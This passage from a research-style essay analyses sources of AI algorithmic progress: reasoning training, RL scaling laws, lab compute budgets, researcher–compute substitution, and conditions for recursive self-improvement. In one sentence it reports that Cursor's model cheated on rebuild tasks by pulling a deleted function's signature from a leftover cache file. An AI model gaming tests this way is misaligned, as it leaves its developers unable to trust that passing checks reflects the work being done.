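Some readers have tried to estimate data's contribution by subtraction. Ho and colleagues' total is about three times the original total in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and these readers took that gap as the most that data could have added over eleven years. A co-author of *On the Origin* rejected both this reading and the opposite one, that the results show how much data matters. The paper uses prediction error, and its link to performance on real tasks is poorly understood. In the co-author's view, many specific changes brought many specific improvements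 that are hard to count in the same units. For example, Patel and Han's 12-fold gain in answering questions need not appear in prediction error on a fixed text.

### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each consisting of a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, and an answer. The program gives the answer a mark of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, subtracts the average mark for that problem from each attempt's mark. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25.

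Even a small experiment involves a lot of text. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 training steps, each using 512 problems with 16 attempts per problem. That is about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens each.

If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into this when its model began to solve most of its training problems. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature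 from a leftover cache file.

### What the shift was worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute earlier models would have needed to match the first reasoning models. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. On that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For Anthropic's models, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100 times. That comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

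About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answered, so a tenfold total means a little over threefold from each. Writing more takes extra compute at every use, since extended thinking multiplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg thought the total was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach's team later estimated a 352-fold gain from the Transformer, but measured it by prediction error and at 2023 scale.

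In *How well does RL scale*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives more of the credit to longer answers. He argues that reinforcement learning mostly lets models make productive use of longer chains of thought, and that the improvement at a fixed length is too small to drive progress. Muse Spark is some evidence against this. Meta penalised long thinking during training, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before its answers grew longer again. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some newer models keep improving with more inference compute per task than they ever used in training. Inference may therefore be able to add more than the half it contributed to Ho and Berg's gain.

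Later measurements suggest that reasoning training helped most where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. The fourth measure gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though there were few early results to compare with.

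Researchers still dispute whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on mathematics solved more problems than the original model at the first attempt, but often fewer when both had 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the original model rarely solved, the trained model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Outside mathematics, the same training data often changed two models' performance in opposite directions. These results are mixed evidence at best that such training will produce the models that generalise that Sutskever wants.

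### Little compute at first, then a great deal

People who stress ideas and people who stress compute can both cite reasoning training as evidence. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without human examples of reasoning, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Ho and Berg thought the early reasoning models had used less than 20% more compute than the models they came from. A tenfold gain from so little extra compute seems to support the view that ideas drive progress.

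Developers then quickly scaled up the idea. Khatri and colleagues estimate that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. About a year after R1, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported a 20-fold increase on the same pre-trained model, by which point post-training had used more compute than pre-training. Cursor is smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, so its ratio may not be typical.

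At first, this rise barely shows in total training compute. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 3.75. Raising reinforcement learning to 100 units is a 27-fold increase, but total training compute grows only 1.9-fold. An analyst who looks only at the total will see a large gain from little extra compute and credit it to better methods. A further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, from 100 units to 1,000, multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted in 2025 that compute for reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and that its growth would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

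Total training compute has recently been a poor guide to progress. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by focusing on post-training for a smaller model. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is within the range of frontier runs a year earlier. But small groups can no longer do reinforcement learning at the frontier. Lambert, who leads Trillium Labs, said at Cornell in November that complete frontier post-training was becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, much as pre-training had by early 2023 (*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

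### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a law as dependable as those for pre-training. They fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, to reinforcement-learning compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%.

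The ceiling depends on the method. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fit is right, no amount of compute would have taken the old recipe to 0.61, so effective compute cannot measure the gain from this idea, even though it was a modest engineering fix. The team also found that some methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones. Fitting the early part of a run can reveal this, so a laboratory with limited compute can at least tell which recipes to drop.

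Runs that stop well short of the ceiling follow a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported this pattern for Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both rules to two runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the simpler rule more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions held up well for mathematics and poorly for coding and planning. Khatri's team also extrapolated only two- to threefold, so these results don't show what another hundredfold increase in compute would bring. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute, but in two video games, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

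How much reinforcement learning can achieve still depends on pre-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models of up to a billion parameters with many combinations of the two. Longer pre-training gave models a better starting point and increased the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for one small model. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pre-training. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* reports the same for coding.

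Ord quantifies Sutskever's point that a model learns relatively little from each long attempt. In Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he reasons that a hard task may take a million tokens and end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. A bit from a pass or fail is more useful because it bears directly on the task, but the problem is real and will get worse as tasks get longer. This gives researchers a reason to look for better methods. For example, with Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point where the model had gone wrong and trained it to act as if it had seen the hint, so that it could learn from one mistake among hundreds of steps.

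### Idea, purchase or product of compute

How much credit ideas get depends heavily on how data is classified. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and compute grows 4.5-fold, so that methods account for 42% of progress. Suppose also that two-thirds of the methods' share is really data, as in Patel and Han's experiment. If data counts as an idea, ideas account for the full 42%. If it is a separate input that developers buy, ideas account for 14% and data for 28%. If it is a product of compute, ideas account for 14% and compute's share rises from 58% to 86%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the data share comes from very small models.

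Whether better data comes from ideas, money or compute depends on the kind of data. Better filtering comes mostly from ideas, though researchers test it by training models, which takes compute. A company with money but few chips can buy expert answers. Distillation and synthetic tasks come mainly from compute. Someone at Cursor had to think of deleting features and asking a model to restore them, but making 25 times as many tasks and having a model attempt them takes chips.

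Improvements in data probably depend increasingly on compute. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed stock can only help so much. Sutskever cited that limit as a reason to go back to research. Developers have responded partly by using models to write training data, which requires more chips. Patel and Han left open whether synthetic text can extend pre-training without making models worse.

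## Whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute

A laboratory that cannot get enough chips may still be able to hire good researchers. Economists would treat researchers' work and the compute for their experiments as two inputs to producing better methods. Laboratories pay for both, so their financial accounts are a good place to start studying the trade-off between them.

### What laboratories spend

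Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Experiments took most of the company's compute that year, even when the total includes compute used to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

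Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was typical by comparing it with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They estimated the cost of final runs by converting the FLOP behind each company's models into GPU-hours, priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, though that is a low estimate because the R&D total still includes work on Hailuo. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found similar proportions for Ai2's OLMo 3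 models.

These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so final runs take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Even so, the three companies spent three to nine times as much on everything else as on final runs. By contrast, DeepSeek's published innovations took about a sixth as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3, but published successes are probably a small part of what a laboratory tries.

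Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip some exploration. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, which settles little with three companies. Epoch AI's wider breakdown of spending, in Epoch AI's data on AI companies, shows how the R&D bill compares with other costs:

| Spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
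|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | under $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
| R&D compute as a share of all expenses | 42% | 45% | 59% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, and its staff figure includes other costs.

The table partly supports what Sutskever told Patel, that SSI's research budget is closer to the largest labs' than the headline sums suggest. More than half of Anthropic's spending went on things other than R&D compute. But its R&D compute in that year alone cost more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by the time of the interview, and Patel's figure of $5 billion to $6 billion a year for OpenAI's experiments is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years and spent all of it on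 compute, OpenAI would have spent five or six times as much a year.

On these numbers, Sutskever's reply about divided compute works only if OpenAI splits its experiments evenly among at least five or six projects, because only then would SSI match it on any one of them. That is plausible for a company with so many products, so his argument holds for a single well-chosen idea. It is weaker if SSI has fifty ideas to test. The largest labs' budgets have also kept growing. Anthropic reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)), more than the $6.8 billion in the table for all of its compute in 2025.

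### Researchers and compute in one formula

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this function:

$$R = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $R$ is research output, $L$ is the work of researchers and $E$ is experimental compute (not the effective compute that $E$ stood for earlier). Each is measured relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight $a$ sets how much researchers matter, and $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make progress by adding only one of them. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research output.

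Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers without buying more compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and

$$R = \left[0.5 \times 10^{-1} + 0.5\right]^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.55} \approx 1.8$$

As the number of researchers grows without limit, the first term vanishes and $R$ approaches 2, so output can never more than double. At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes $L^{a}E^{1-a}$, and ten times as many researchers raise output 3.2-fold ($\sqrt{10}$). At an elasticity of 2 they raise it 4.3-fold.

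A weight of 0.5 for researchers is probably too high. If a company chooses its inputs to get the most research for its money, the share of its budget spent on each input equals that input's weight at the present mix. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share at OpenAI in 2024 between 59% and 75%, with a central estimate of two-thirds. R&D compute made up 75% of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at MiniMax, and 72% at Z.ai. A weight of one-third for researchers therefore looks more realistic.

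The table also gives the reverse calculation, which is how many times more researchers a laboratory would need to match a rival with ten times its compute.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the researchers, $a = 1/2$ | Output with 10 times the researchers, $a = 1/3$ | Researchers needed to offset a tenth of the compute, $a = 1/2$ | Researchers needed to offset a tenth of the compute, $a = 1/3$ |
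|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 81 times | impossible |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

The 0.83 row corresponds to $\rho = -0.2$, a value Tom Davidson of Forethought discussed in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He calculated that at this value, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, assuming researchers and compute have roughly equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the limit falls to about eightfold.

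If researchers and compute are complements, losing researchers slows progress much more than adding them speeds it up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a much larger research workforce could bring a substantial speed-up, and asks readers to consider the reverse case, in which progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That slowdown is probable, but it is weak evidence for the speed-up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a weight of one-third on researchers, a tenth of the researchers would produce a quarter of the output, while ten times as many would produce only 1.4 times the output.

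There is a decent argument that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute cannot be far below 1. Leading laboratories have increased their compute per researcher by orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, buying still more compute would by now be nearly pointless, but the laboratories keep buying it. The usual reply is that compute should be measured in useful experiments rather than FLOP. Convincing experiments may need more compute as frontier models grow, in which case a laboratory with a thousand times the compute could run far fewer than a thousand times as many of them.

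### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from what laboratories had bought. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. In their baseline model, a company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost follows the rule

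$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is headcount, $w$ is the average wage, $p$ is the price of renting compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Wages rose and compute got much cheaper over the period. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per person, the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58.

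Their second model counts experiments instead of FLOP. A laboratory whose research compute equals its training compute can run one experiment at full frontier size, or a thousand if results at a thousandth of that size carry over reliably. Compute got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. Laboratories kept buying both inputs even as experiments became relatively more expensive, which is how buyers of complements behave. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

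The data are too thin to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. A note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses the same report and lists $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research. But if final runs cost only about $500 million, most of the $3 billion must have gone to other work. Experiments may therefore have taken nine times as much compute as final runs, rather than the third that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

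If the true ratio stayed the same, assuming the wrong one only shifts the constant. If it changed over the decade, the error matters a lot, especially in the second model. A fixed ratio means that every laboratory could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure. Once they control for training compute, the estimate depends only on how headcount moved with prices. They acknowledged that this could make the second result badly wrong.

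The baseline estimate of 2.58 is less secure than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes. They described the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept in this case. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive".

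The baseline model assumes that useful experiments never have to get bigger, while the second model assumes that they have to grow as fast as frontier models do. In Barnett's catalogue of innovations, the compute used to develop adopted innovations grew at a rate between those extremes, which suggests that the necessary size of experiments did too. At that rate, a laboratory whose research compute grew as fast as its training compute could run about 1.6 times as many experiments of the necessary size each year as the year before. If some researchers ran larger experiments than they needed, the number of useful experiments has grown faster than that.

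Better methods don't clearly make up for a lack of compute. A technique that halves the compute needed for a result lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments of the same quality, but it also lets the leading laboratories train better models on the same chips. If experiments must use models comparable to the leading ones to be convincing, the laboratory can run no more of them than before.

### Smaller laboratories as a test

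Competition between companies provides a cruder test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with far less compute can catch up through ingenuity. It reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Companies with less compute have some reason to be more inventive, since a shortage of chips makes efficiency more valuable and a failed gamble wastes less compute in a small run. DeepSeek developed GRPO under those conditions.

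But the rich laboratories also have an advantage in hiring researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of both researchers and compute, so it is hard to tell from history which mattered. The Transformer was developed with small experiments, though, which suggests that Google's researchers may have mattered more than its chips.

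Laboratories with less compute can also copy others' work. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, when DeepMind had published only an outline of the design. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. But laboratories with more compute can copy too, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on exploration than on final training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that training on a stronger model's output could shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but that laboratories with less compute probably can't close it. This judgement is based on scattered examples and concerns frontier models, not last year's.

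### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that further statistical analysis of messy historical data would add little, and they proposed experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test how well methods that work in small runs carry over to large ones. A third would measure how much software progress comes from data. But few organisations have enough compute to test whether a method works at frontier scale.

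Patel and Han's experiment with old and new recipes and texts addresses the third proposal at small scale. No one seems to have tried the first yet. Cunningham and colleagues said they would like AI companies to run a trial that randomly varies the amounts of labour and compute, and suggested using AI agents instead of human staff to make it cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

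The survey would be a poor way to estimate the elasticity, at least with those numbers. If researchers have a weight of one-third, doubling them raises output 1.20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.26-fold at 1 and 1.30-fold at 2. No manager can judge progress that finely. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the three elasticities much better (output would rise 1.4-fold, 2.2-fold and 3.0-fold, respectively), but few managers have seen an increase that large.

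### Ideas that get harder to find

Even if researchers can replace compute, each additional researcher may add less than the last. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, showed that the steady doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

The standard model, due to the economist Charles Jones, separates two causes:

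$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency $A$, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses 0.7 in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, so doubling the staff produces only $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6, times the work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and a team of fixed size triples efficiency in a year, from 1 to 3, it will keep adding 2 a year. Efficiency then goes to 5 and 7, and annual growth falls from threefold to 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold.

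Returns to research are $\lambda/\beta$. When efficiency grows steadily, this equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency if returns are 1 and quadruples it if returns are 2. Ideas can get harder to find while returns stay high. For example, the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over roughly forty years, or about 7% a year, while chip density grew about 35% a year, so returns were around 5.

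The evidence for AI is weaker than for chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) sets out methods for estimating returns to research when data are scarce, and Whitfill and Wu describe the results as imperfect and mixed across fields. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also examines past software progress. Cunningham and colleagues take both studies to show that software progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

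Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty that extends below 1. Counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the shortcut connections that the Transformer took from image recognition. The estimates also use an average rate of algorithmic progress, though the true rate may have changed.

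Their second method uses OpenAI's own growth since late 2022. Its compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while efficiency is assumed to have tripled. In logarithms, with two-thirds of the weight on compute, that gives

$$\frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

Cunningham and colleagues reach almost the same answer, 1, by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. This agreement gives only limited support, because both calculations use the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and Whitfill's formula would give returns of 0.4 if algorithms improved 1.6-fold a year and 2.0 if they improved tenfold, so the dispute over how fast algorithms improve carries over fully to returns.

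All these returns apply when researchers and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed and the elasticity is 1, only researchers' one-third weight counts, so Ho and Whitfill divide the returns by three. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and a permanent tenfold increase in researchers would eventually raise efficiency only 2.5-fold to 4.3-fold. The gain would be smaller with an elasticity below 1. With an elasticity well above 1, researchers could in time replace most of the missing compute, and returns would move back towards 1.2 to 1.9. The Jones model also puts no limit on speed, so with enough researchers it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

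## AI systems as a source of research ideas

AI agents now do some research work that only people used to do, such as writing code, running experiments and monitoring training runs. A laboratory that is short of researchers can therefore use inference compute to make up part of the gap, but a shortage of chips then reduces its research labor as well as its experiments.

Suppose the formula for combining researchers and compute has an elasticity of 1, with a weight of one-third for researchers and two-thirds for compute. If the staff stays the same, ten times the compute raises research output 4.6-fold ($10^{2/3}$). If agents did all the researchers' work, the laboratory could spend a third of its compute on agents and the rest on experiments, and ten times the compute would produce ten times the research. No laboratory has automated all of its researchers' work, but every task that moves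 from people to agents makes research output depend more on compute. That weakens Sutskever's case for a small company with better ideas. Such a company can rent agents, but the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released.

Spending on AI agents is growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. Among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of users went from about $1,000 of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using up to $23,000 a day by November.

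### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better agents could build better models, which would make better agents, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham and colleagues think the explosion might not happen, because the difficulty of finding ideas may grow faster than machines' ability to find them, or some other input may run short. They study self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed.

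Their condition follows from the Jones model, in which efficiency $A$ grows at the rate $\theta R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$ and $R$ is research effort. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency raises a model's capability by $c$%, and that a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by $s$%. Research effort is then proportional to $A^{cs}$, which gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta\,\frac{(A^{cs})^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = \theta A^{\lambda c s - \beta}$$

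Growth speeds up as $A$ rises only if the exponent is positive, which means

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times s \times c > 1$$

The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the returns to research, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency.

For example, suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Without help from AI, a tenfold rise in efficiency cuts its growth rate to a tenth. With a product of 0.6, the growth rate falls only to 0.4 times its starting value, and with a product of 1.5, it rises to 3.2 times that value. So AI can speed up research a great deal, but a laboratory still needs more people or chips to keep up the pace while the product is below 1.

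Cunningham's team estimated the product using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so each extra point represents the same proportional gain. Across models, multiplying training compute by $e$ (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as the same factor of extra compute, so $c$ is 6.5. They also set returns to research at 1, so the condition becomes $s > 1/6.5$, meaning each point must add about 15% to research effort.

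They then made a rough estimate of what a point has added so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point, which is too little to meet the condition.

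The survey is weak evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Cunningham's team also considers the fourfold figure very likely too high. The fourfold figure is for people's productivity, whereas research effort also includes compute for experiments. If researchers have a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises it only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

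The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the disputed rate at which methods improve:

| Improvement in methods per year | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.4 | about 40% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2 | 8% |

A gain of 3% per point is too small to sustain the loop in any row of the table. A gain of 9% is enough if methods improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess in February. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change, and Cunningham's team expects each point to be worth more as models improve. They noted that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was sustaining itself by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

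### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence covers a single company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

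The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

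METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

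There are good reasons not to credit AI with all of the year's acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, so a single new training method may be enough to nearly double the pace. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, which was a large jump in the spring of 2026, to human research done without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, quotes the company as saying that it had interviewed the people involved. Anthropic's account is compatible with METR's 80% figure, which describes October, but it means that people's ideas produced a good part of the year's gains.

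Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers' work must go for AI progress to double in speed. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, they account for 42% of progress and must improve 3.4 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. She gives researchers and experimental compute equal weight, so researchers' work must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4- to 9-fold. She puts the present speedup at around tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest 12-fold.

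If researchers have the one-third weight that laboratories' spending suggests, they would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast to double or triple the pace of progress, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The top of that range is hard to believe. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) separately calculated a lower bound on the actual speed-up. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and he found that if the new code is as good as the old, agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. Either researchers count for more than their share of spending, or the estimated doubling of progress is too high, or experimental compute has also grown faster.

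Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for more experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which leaves open the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. His model, borrowed from Greenblatt, is

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

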